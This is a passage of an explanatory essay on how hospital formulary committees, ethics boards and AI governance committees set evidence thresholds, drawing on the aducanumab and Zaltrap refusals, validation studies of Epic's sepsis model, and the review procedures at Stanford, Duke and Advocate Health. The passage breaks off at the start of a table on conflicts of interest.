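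Schiff and colleagues accept that doctors also underuse some good drugs, but point out that many of these are generics already on the formulary. This doesn't show how often a strict committee keeps out a new drug that would have helped patients. Those patients are hard to count, whereas patients harmed by a listed drug may appear in the hospital's incident reports.

The checklist was based on experience, and as of 2012 nobody had systematically tested whether it changed committees' decisions or patients' health. Schiff and colleagues listed what a test should examine, including whether the checklist kept out drugs that later proved highly valuable. Nobody appears to have run such a test since. The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy, a professional society, attached an earlier version to the template that insurers use to request information from drug companies. This suggests that people in the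 field found the questions sensible, but the checklist's users would want stronger evidence than that for a drug.

### What persuades committee members

For *What constitutes evidence in hospital new drug decision making?* (2004), Jenkings and Barber observed and recorded the drug committees of two English general hospitals and found that members considered much more than trials. Discussion usually started with the scientific evidence and moved on to cost. These were often not enough for a decision the hospital could put into practice, so members also took into account whether doctors were already prescribing the drug, what its manufacturer was doing, what other committees had decided, patient demand, clinicians' excitement and the applicant's personality.

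It is reasonable to consider some of this local knowledge. If doctors already prescribe a drug, that helps the committee predict how much they will use it after listing. Considering the applicant's personality is harder to defend, although a committee might want to know whether this person will keep to a restriction. Outsiders should worry more that members explained their decisions in scientific terms even when local knowledge had filled gaps in the evidence. Someone reading only the official reasons could think the committee had required more evidence than it did.

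*The Role of Evidence in the Decision-Making Process of Selecting Essential Medicines* reports something similar from Tanzania, though for a national medicines list rather than a hospital's. Most interviewees called their approach evidence-based, but all acknowledged that nobody had prepared summaries of the evidence on efficacy and safety. They said they knew it from clinical experience. In *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?*, Parrish (2018) draws on years of sitting on and chairing American committees. He considers members' habit of generalising from memorable patients a major obstacle to objective review, and notes that few researchers have studied how committees decide.

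In Chile, hospitals' actual standards of evidence fell well short of their stated ones. Collao, Smith and Barber (2013), in *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals*, interviewed staff at seven large hospitals in 2008. All seven had a committee and an application form with a space for scientific evidence. One member described the evidence doctors submitted as "very weak", and some pharmacists said that doctors had simply written "because I need it". Both applicants and pharmacists named drug company representatives as a source of scientific articles. Committee members did not feel able to challenge specialists in other fields, so they mostly discussed cost.

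Doctors could also avoid the committee by asking for an "exceptional purchase", which took a day or less and managers rarely refused. One chief pharmacist counted eight formulary applications and well over 2,000 exceptional purchases in 2007. When requests for a drug became too numerous to process one by one, the committee added it to the formulary without discussing the evidence. Only 16 of the 41 doctors interviewed knew of a policy that involved a committee.

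In effect, a hospital therefore demands only as much evidence as its easiest approval route requires. The exception route that American guidelines recommend becomes a way to bypass the committee if nobody ever refuses a request. Practice may be worse at other Chilean hospitals, because half of those Collao and colleagues invited declined to take part, and those that accepted thought well of their committees.

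Committees in South Africa's Gauteng province followed textbook practice more closely. *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications* (Matlala, Gous and colleagues, 2020) covers 26 meetings of 13 public-sector committees in 2013 and 2014. At the most specialised hospitals, clinicians requesting a drug summarised the trials and then took questions. One committee turned down a request concerning patients with severe pneumonia after its reviewer found a 33% rate of bone pain and no paper that clearly showed fewer deaths. Smaller hospitals mostly checked whether a drug was on the national essential medicines list and what it cost.

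Even at the larger hospitals, some clinicians relied on experience instead of trials, and most committees did not use the standard application forms that the rules required. But committees made good use of the options between approval and rejection. One approved a glaucoma drug for 20 patients a year and suggested that the doctors report back on progress. Others asked for a guideline on who could receive a drug. For a very expensive drug, a committee could confirm that it was medically justified and leave the chief executive to decide whether the hospital could afford it.

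Members may have been more careful than usual because an observer sat in on these meetings. Still, the three studies suggest that a committee's written threshold for evidence matters less than whether someone prepares the evidence independently, whether members feel able to question a specialist, and whether doctors can get the drug without asking the committee.

### What an ethics board must find

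An IRB can't require proof that an investigational drug works, so the Common Rule instead requires it to find that the investigator has minimised the risks to participants. The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits participants can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

Investigators minimise risk partly through how they design a study. They must use sound methods that don't expose people to unnecessary risk and, where appropriate, rely on procedures that patients are already having. If a patient is due for a blood test, for example, a nurse can draw the research sample through the same needle.

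A board can therefore approve a trial without any evidence that the drug helps, as long as it can judge the risks from laboratory, animal or earlier human studies. It may reject a trial with too few participants to answer its question, even if the risks are modest, because the trial would produce little knowledge to justify them. The board counts only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment that participants would receive anyway. It should also disregard possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as changes in public policy.

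The burden of proof is clearer with an IRB than with a formulary committee. An IRB may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every criterion, so an investigator who leaves one unaddressed doesn't get approval.

IRBs review riskier studies more closely, but they apply mostly the same approval criteria at each level of review. Exempt studies are largely excused from these criteria. A single member can review a minimal-risk study if it is of a type on a federal list, but must apply the same criteria as the full board, and only the full board can reject the study. Boards sometimes disagree about how risky a given study is.

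For research on children, the standard changes with the risk. The board can approve a study that poses more than minimal risk if the child may benefit directly and the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. If the child has no prospect of direct benefit, the risk may be only slightly more than minimal, and the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's condition. The federal government must decide whether to allow anything riskier.

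Drug lists can also have tiers of review, though usually less formal ones. Perumal-Pillay and Suleman (2020), in *Understanding the decision making process of selection of medicines*, interviewed formulary managers at seven South African companies that run or administer private health insurance. The companies generally added a generic drug without a new review if the regulator considered it equivalent and it cost no more than the drugs they already listed. A new compound, or a near-copy of an existing drug, could face a full review.

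### When hospitals refuse an approved drug

The clearest sign that formulary committees set their own threshold for evidence is that they sometimes refuse drugs the FDA has approved. Two American refusals are well documented, though they are unusual because they made national news and involved hospitals with far more specialists than most.

The colorectal cancer drug ziv-aflibercept (Zaltrap) came on the market in August 2012 at about $11,000 a month. Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided not to use it. According to The New York Times, doctors there said Zaltrap extended median survival by 1.4 months, the same as bevacizumab (Avastin), which they already had, but Zaltrap cost twice as much. Leonard Saltz, who chaired the hospital's formulary committee, and two colleagues explained the decision in a New York Times opinion piece, *In Cancer Care, Cost Matters* (2012).

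In a 2013 report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, Saltz later described "a lot of angst" over the decision because the hospital had never before considered cost for a new cancer drug. His co-author Peter Bach called it an easy choice in Managed Care's *Pushback on Zaltrap's Price Highlights Sensitive End-of-Life Issue*, since Avastin was also slightly more convenient for patients and possibly less toxic. The burden of proof was on the new drug, so the hospital could reject Zaltrap for having no demonstrated advantage to justify its price, without proving that it was worse.

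The month after the opinion piece appeared, Zaltrap's manufacturer, Sanofi, halved the price. The Hospitalist's *Clear benefits must substantiate costs* reported that the company planned to do this by discounting the drug for all wholesale buyers. Scientific American's guest blog *Why Sanofi's Zaltrap Deal Won't Help Patients* disputed that patients would benefit.

The dispute over aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was about whether it helped patients at all. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, reviewed the evidence in *Aducanumab Monograph* (VA Pharmacy Benefits Management Services, 2021). Two identically designed trials had stopped early, in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The fuller results conflicted. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than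 those on placebo over 78 weeks, on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily function. In the other, the high dose made no difference.

The FDA nevertheless approved aducanumab in June 2021 through its accelerated pathway, which allows approval based on a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Brain scans in the more favourable trial showed that the high dose cut amyloid by 71%. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

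The VA's reviewers accepted that the drug removed amyloid but did not consider that enough. They cited research that put the smallest decline that matters at 1 point on the 18-point scale for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for those with mild Alzheimer's. Those thresholds apply to the change in one patient, while 0.39 is an average difference between groups, so they can be compared only roughly.

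The reviewers also compared aducanumab with the Alzheimer's drugs the VA already stocked. The older drugs beat placebo by about 1 to 2.5 points on a common test of memory and thinking. In the better of its two trials, high-dose aducanumab beat placebo by 1.4 points on a slightly different version of the test, so its benefit was about as small as theirs. But more than half of the trial participants were already taking another Alzheimer's drug, so some of aducanumab's effect may have been in addition to that drug's. Its risks were substantial. Scans showed brain swelling in 35% of patients on the high dose, compared with 2.7% on placebo, and about a quarter of those with swelling on the drug had symptoms.

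The reviewers recommended against offering aducanumab, and in August the VA said it would not add the drug to its national formulary, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer’s drug* (2021). The reviewers allowed exceptions, but only a VA dementia specialist could prescribe the drug, and the patient needed confirmed amyloid, a recent brain scan, a genetic test and a signed consent form. These conditions were much stricter than those for the exceptional purchases in Chile.

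Other health systems reached the same conclusion. Mass General Brigham's formulary committee, in Boston, reviewed the clinical, economic and operational issues, and the health system attributed its refusal to the data on safety and efficacy. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan also declined, and Fortune (2022) adds Johns Hopkins. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could still prescribe the drug, but their patients had to receive it elsewhere, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai say they won't administer Aduhelm*. The Cleveland Clinic and Mass General Brigham both promised to reconsider if new data appeared, so their refusals were close to deferrals.

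Hospitals also could not assume that their older patients would do as well on Aduhelm as the people in its trials had. Most people on Medicare had risk factors for brain swelling that would have excluded them from those trials, according to Alzforum's *Aduhelm Administration Remains a Trickle, ARIA a Concern*.

The Alzheimer's Association, a national patient organisation, objected to the Cleveland Clinic's refusal, Ideastream Public Media (2021) reported. In an editorial carried by The Hospitalist, the ethicist Cynthia Geppert argued that the VA had given too little weight to patients' right to choose, even with its exception route. She still defended its decision on the whole, because she thought dementia drugs should meet the same scientific standard as other drugs. Her argument seems right to me for a drug with this safety record, since desperate patients have a stronger claim to an exception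 than to a lower standard for everyone.

Biogen cut the price sharply in December 2021, from about $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare decided to require more rigorous new studies for amyloid drugs with weaker existing evidence. If a drug had been approved on a surrogate outcome, Medicare would cover it only for patients in randomised trials. CMS's *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022) allowed drugs with direct evidence of clinical benefit to qualify for coverage in less rigorous studies, including ones that used data from routine care.

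Biogen then abandoned aducanumab and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit (Biogen, 2024). The company said that it had failed to find a partner or outside funding, and that the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. By then lecanemab, which also targets amyloid, had won the FDA's traditional approval, so the hospitals' doubts about aducanumab did not hold for every drug of its kind. Because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial, the case for refusing aducanumab still rests on what the hospitals knew in 2021.

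## How much evidence an AI tool should need before use

The VA's reviewers agreed that aducanumab removed amyloid from the brain, but turned it down because they weren't convinced that patients were better off. AI committees face the same problem when a model predicts well but hasn't been shown to help patients. Vendors often emphasize a predictive model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk. But the model's alerts help patients only if they arrive before clinicians have noticed the problem, someone is free to respond, and earlier treatment improves outcomes.

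A more accurate model may not improve care if staff don't have time to act on its results. Suppose a model flags 30 patients a day for a visit from a nurse who has time for ten. If a new version only ranks patients 11 to 30 more accurately, its AUROC is higher but the nurse still visits the same ten patients. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care tries to catch this problem before launch. Stanford's data scientists run a simulation that combines the model's accuracy with the number of staff available and the value of each possible outcome, such as days spent in hospital.

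### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test results | The model ranks patients well in the vendor's chosen data | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation (independent researchers test it on other patients) | Whether its performance survives a change of hospital | Whether it will work in this hospital |
| Local validation on past records | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | Whether live data reach the model in time and in the right form |
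| Silent trial | Live accuracy, and how many alerts staff would get | What staff would do about them |
| Before-and-after study | Whether care or outcomes changed after launch | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Whether the tool, as staff used it, helped patients | Whether a hospital with other staff and routines would get the same result |

The strongest evidence of benefit is at the bottom, but the rest is still needed. For example, a committee can't learn from a randomised trial in another city that its own hospital's laboratory sends results in different units.

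In Stanford's silent trials, the data scientists check that the model handles live data as intended, that its scores match what they expected from tests on past records, and that neither the data nor the scores shift during the trial. They then run what they call a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the output and act on it. The hospital may randomise this step.

A silent trial also measures accuracy with less bias than a test after launch. Researchers commonly identify sepsis from patient records, partly by checking for a culture and a course of antibiotics. Once nurses can see the alerts, an alert may prompt someone to order both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured,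 although the rate of sepsis at their hospitals did not rise after launch.

The same effect can spoil a before-and-after study. Suppose 100 patients a year receive a sepsis diagnosis and 15 of them die. The hospital switches on an alert, staff order more tests, and doctors diagnose another 25 patients with mild sepsis they would previously have missed. All 25 recover. The death rate falls from 15% to 12% even though the alert has saved no one.

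A randomised trial avoids this if it compares deaths among all patients, whatever their diagnosis, but it needs many patients. Even if the alert had no effect on who received a diagnosis, detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. The University of Michigan's hospital, where Wong and colleagues counted 1,345 cases in four months, could enrol both groups in about 19 months. The small hospital in the earlier example, with 24 cases in six months, would need more than 130 years. Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients would require even more patients.

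Before approving an alert, most hospitals can reasonably demand an external validation and a silent trial, but not their own randomised trial. A committee that skips either of the first two should have a reason.

### How prevalence changes what an alert is worth

Two further measures describe an alert at a particular threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert catches. Specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the alert stays silent. Together with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, they determine the positive predictive value:

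Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hospital where 2% of patients have a condition, 14% of the alerts from a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and the tool catches 16. It also fires for 98 of the 980 who don't have it, so 16 of its 114 alerts are correct.

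If 10% of patients have the condition, then out of 1,000 patients the alert correctly flags 80 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who don't. Its positive predictive value is 47%, although the model is no better. To reach 47% in the first hospital with the same sensitivity, the alert's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%.

A vendor could also truthfully report that, in the first hospital, 99.5% of patients who trigger no alert are free of the condition. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of all patients there are free of it.

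A committee should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold its hospital will use, and put its own prevalence into the formula. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. The best-known example is a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' electronic record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a statement by the company's chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 or 20 minutes.

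Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. In an information sheet, Epic told customers that the model could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.76.

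In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model in JAMA Internal Medicine. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

The researchers also found that with an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The alerts might have helped in 183 flagged hospitalisations, or one in 38, where the patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

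Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients who may be at risk, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would likely have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

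The point about the threshold is weak, because the AUROC would have been 0.63 at any threshold. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it could only have increased the share of cases missed, which was already two thirds.

The point about tuning is better, but if a model needs local adjustment to perform well, the figure on the vendor's information sheet doesn't describe how the model will perform when a hospital first switches it on.

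Epic's figure and Michigan's differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Before comparing two AUROCs, a committee has to check that they refer to the same outcome.

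Results also varied a great deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or encounters, and reports an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. A hospital can therefore learn little from the average about how the tool would perform on its own wards.

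#### Alerts that follow the doctor

In a second Michigan study, in 2024, researchers measured how the model's accuracy depended on the timing of its scores. They used scores it had already produced for 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62%, close to the 2021 result, when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

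The researchers think the model had picked up signs in the record of what doctors already suspected, much like the antibiotic orders in UC San Diego's example. All three figures come from the same model and patients, and a vendor could have reported any of them as the model's accuracy. A committee can ask a vendor which predictions its figure includes, and at what point in a patient's care it stopped counting them.

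#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out, and released it in August 2022. The company also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can now fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues say the new design dealt with earlier methodological concerns, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor.

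They tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
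| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. These results give little reason to keep the old version, but by Epic's count more than 100 organisations still had it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

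MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. A hospital with patients like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the cases that a threshold of 14 catches.

Another limitation is that Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour unless a blood count has come back. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Before approving the model, a committee would want to know how quickly its own emergency department gets blood counts back.

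Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston, ran the second version silently from August to October 2024, without fine-tuning it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two analyses of the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The usual method takes each hospitalisation's highest score, either from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

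The second way is closer to what a nurse experiences. Each hour, the researchers took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Both fell partly because an early alert for a patient who develops sepsis two days later now counts as false.

Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got better results, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Their hospitals had fine-tuned the model, but the researchers also averaged the results differently, so it isn't clear how much of the difference fine-tuning explains. Even with these better results, staff at those hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case.

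Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after the first one, which substantially reduced the number of alerts in their analysis. But when Tuttle and colleagues modelled silencing repeats for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later, useful alert. The silencing rule is one of the tool's settings, so a hospital should include it in the silent trial.

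In the Tufts data, patients over 69 had more than half of the sepsis cases, and the AUROC for them was 0.75 even with the method more favorable to the tool.

The evidence for the model is now fairly good on ranking and timing, but poor on false alarms. None of these studies shows whether the second version saves lives, the outcome that would justify the interruptions. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

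### What three health systems ask for

All this may be a reason to test every tool thoroughly, but testing takes staff. Stanford, Duke and Advocate Health, a large system in the south-eastern and midwestern United States, have each published a review procedure, and they allocate their effort differently.

Stanford's review is called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable AI models. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a page from the Stanford group that does the ethical part of these reviews, Stanford Health Care requires a FURM review for every proposed AI tool. In the first stage, staff assess whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem, run the simulation described above, project the costs, and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about where their values might conflict. The second stage covers installation and who will be responsible for the tool. In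 the third, staff plan the silent and loud deployments and the monitoring.

Callahan and colleagues report on the first six tools. Two went ahead, one that screens for narrowed leg arteries and one that improves documentation and billing codes. They explain why three of the others did not, and cost was a factor in each case. A tool to find heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. Another, meant to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department, required full-time nurses for a fairly small group. A model for hospital-acquired sepsis would have needed outside funding because, on the performance data then available, the cost of the cases it missed was so high compared with the benefit of those it caught.

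The Stanford team could complete one assessment a month, each covering one stage for one tool, and hoped to bring three to five projects a year into use. That is slow for a large hospital, but a month of analysis looks cheap next to the cost of building one model into a workflow, which an estimate cited by Callahan and colleagues puts at over $200,000. Stanford was still using FURM in January 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

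Duke's oversight covers a wider range of tools. Every algorithm that may affect patient care must be registered with its oversight programme, ABCDS (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support). According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, this includes formulas and rules that doctors agreed among themselves, with no machine learning. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme was managing 52 models.

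A model at Duke passes through checkpoints as it moves from development towards general use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review that sorts its studies by Duke's phases, describes a development phase with tests on past data, followed by a silent evaluation on live data. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence Duke looks for, including the training plan, screenshots of what users will see, a fact sheet they can open, and a record of any change to the model's inputs, threshold or intended action that could alter its regulatory position. The committee may also require an approved IRB protocol before clinical use, which involves the ethics board when a rollout is actually an experiment.

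Advocate Health's procedure, FAIR-AI, is designed to settle easy cases quickly. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-question screen covering matters such as possible harm, sensitive data and whether users can understand the output. A tool that passes all ten questions counts as low risk. About half of the tools reviewed so far have been low risk, and typical examples are office software and cybersecurity tools.

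A sepsis alert would fail the screen because it supports a diagnosis. A data scientist and the clinical leader who wants the tool would then go through a longer list of questions. Has the FDA cleared it for this use? Is there substantial evidence, including from similar hospitals, that the benefits outweigh the risks? Does it work well in all the important groups of patients? For the last two questions, either "no" or "uncertain" counts as high risk. A tool is also high risk if it still needs local validation, and a sepsis alert almost certainly would, given how much the Epic model varied between four health systems.

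This puts the burden of proof on the requester, as the Schiff checklist does for drugs. If the requester doesn't meet it, the tool isn't automatically refused. High-risk tools go to the AI governance committee, which can approve them with conditions, limit them to a pilot or research study, or reject them.

Wells and colleagues found that many tools lacked the evidence for adoption and needed more research or a pilot first. They advise hospitals to let the staff who screen requests reject any without proper documents, because otherwise those staff have to search for the information themselves.

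Of the three, FAIR-AI is probably the easiest for an ordinary hospital to copy, because it reserves the demanding work for tools that could hurt someone. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) also recommends matching the amount of review to the risk. FAIR-AI's weak point is its screen, which relies on people correctly predicting the worst case before anyone has used the tool. Stanford's simulation would be a good addition for any alert that depends on staff having time to respond.

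All three procedures rely on information from the vendor, which hospitals may soon find harder to get because ONC is ending its disclosure requirement for predictive tools. The history of the Epic model suggests that a committee's own questionnaire should now ask how the vendor defined the outcome, whether it counted predictions made after treatment had begun, how many hospitals supplied the test data, whether those hospitals had tuned the model first, and how the model performed at the worst of them. If a vendor answers only with an average AUROC, the committee still has only the evidence described in the top row of the table.

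### Trials, and the problem of generative tools

At least one sepsis alert has been tested in a randomised trial. MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University, both in Cleveland, ran the trial in the emergency department, and Healthcare IT News covered it in 2021 in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and other prescribers, and patients received antibiotics sooner.

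The Cleveland trial took place before Epic released the second version of its model. The same model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan may still have been useful in Cleveland, because the trial tested an alert together with a pharmacist who could act on it, in a department where signs of sepsis often appear early. The speed of antibiotics is also a surrogate outcome, not a measure of survival. A hospital that bought the same software and sent the warnings only to busy doctors couldn't count on the same result.

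Even the first rows of the table are hard to apply to generative tools. Wells and colleagues say the usual validation standards often can't be applied to generative models at all, so they rely on expert review and user feedback instead. Published research offers limited help. In *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, 89% of the studies relied on benchmarks or simulations. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 5% used real patient data and 0.2% looked at administrative tasks.

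Stanford only partially reviewed a tool that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. The team skipped the usefulness simulation and the financial projections, looked only at the ethical issues, and let the project go to a pilot. That was defensible because clinicians would read the drafts before sending them, although it assumed they would read them carefully.

For note-writing tools, a committee has to decide which benefit to measure. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, told a webinar in January 2026 that the hospital uses AI scribes because doctors see patients "better", not because they see more of them. A committee can accept that goal and still ask for evidence that the tool achieves it. Hospitals rarely have enough licences for everyone at first, so they could assign them by lottery and compare clinicians with and without the tool on time spent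 writing, errors in the notes and patients' own accounts of the visit. Even a medium-sized hospital could run this randomised trial, and unlike a sepsis trial, it doesn't have to wait for deaths.

### Do high thresholds keep out useful tools?

Evidence requirements inevitably keep out some good tools. If a sepsis alert works, patients go without it while the hospital runs a six-month silent trial. Leaders and developers whom Wells and colleagues interviewed worried that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave their health system behind the rest of the market. Patients who miss out on a good tool are as hard to count as those who miss out on a good drug.

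Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the share of hospitals checking the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. But Bielick and colleagues, who argue strongly for local testing, admit that it takes money, expertise and enough patients, and that hospitals serving the most vulnerable people tend to have the least of all three. If a hospital can't afford testing, they would question whether it should use the tool at all rather than let it skip the testing. They also want vendors to supply ready-made validation software and governments to fund shared facilities.

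The first of those answers, taken literally, would leave rural patients without tools that city patients have, including some that work. Pooling cases across hospitals is more promising. If 25 small hospitals each had 24 sepsis cases in six months, together they would have 600, enough to estimate the share of cases the alert catches to within about four percentage points. The average could still hide a hospital where the model fails, as the results for Epic's first version did, so each hospital would also need the simpler checks on its own data feeds and alert numbers.

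The other reply to the objection is conditional approval, in which the committee allows limited use of a tool while the hospital collects the missing evidence. Advocate's pilots and Stanford's loud deployments both work this way. This approach suits a tool that has passed a silent trial when the remaining question is how staff will use it, since only live use can answer that. A tool with no independent evidence of accuracy is better tested in a silent trial first, which can supply that evidence without exposing anyone to a bad alert.

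Conditions attached to an approval can go unmet, as when Biogen did not finish the required trial of aducanumab. Hospitals also find a tool harder to test once they depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but their hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

Before launch, a conditional approval should specify which wards will use the tool, what outcome will be measured, who will report it, and what result would count as failure. It should also set an end date, after which the hospital switches the tool off unless the committee votes to keep it. Without that date, the burden of proof shifts from those who want the tool to those who want to remove it.

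## Conflicts of interest among requesters, members and hospitals

Under Advocate Health's FAIR-AI procedure, the clinical leader who wants an AI tool helps answer the questions used to decide whether the tool is high risk. If the vendor pays that leader to give talks, the leader has a conflict of interest, meaning a secondary interest that could bias a judgment about patients' welfare. The leader may still answer every question fairly. Grundy, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability*, describe a conflict of interest as a situation rather than an act, so having one isn't in itself a breach of duty. A committee can ask the leader to step aside without accusing anyone of bias, which it could rarely prove from a single decision.

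A hospital can also have a conflict of interest. If it will earn royalties on a sepsis alert that its staff built, this institutional conflict affects every committee member who works there, including those with no personal ties to vendors.

Conflicts of interest need not involve money. A doctor who has spent three years building a model may want it approved to help earn a promotion, and a committee member may find it hard to vote against a friend's project. *Members of the Same Club*, a study of how American IRBs handle conflicts, lists the desire for professional recognition as an example of a nonfinancial conflict. It links the growing attention to conflicts in research to the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead investigator held shares in a company that stood to gain millions of dollars, depending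 on the results. A volunteer would have wanted to know about the shares, even though they don't prove that money affected how he ran the experiment.

### Doctors who request drugs

In *Physicians Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, Chren and Landefeld (1994) surveyed doctors at a university hospital about their dealings with drug companies. The sample included all 40 full-time attending physicians who had asked the hospital's formulary committee to add a drug between January 1989 and October 1990, and 80 others chosen at random from those who had made no request. Of these 120 doctors, 105 answered. This was a nested case-control study, which compares people who did something with people who didn't and looks for earlier differences between them.

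The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. For example, if 20% of the other doctors had taken money from drug companies, an odds ratio of 5.1 would mean that 56% of the requesters had.

| Comparison | Tie to drug companies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
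|---|---|---|---|
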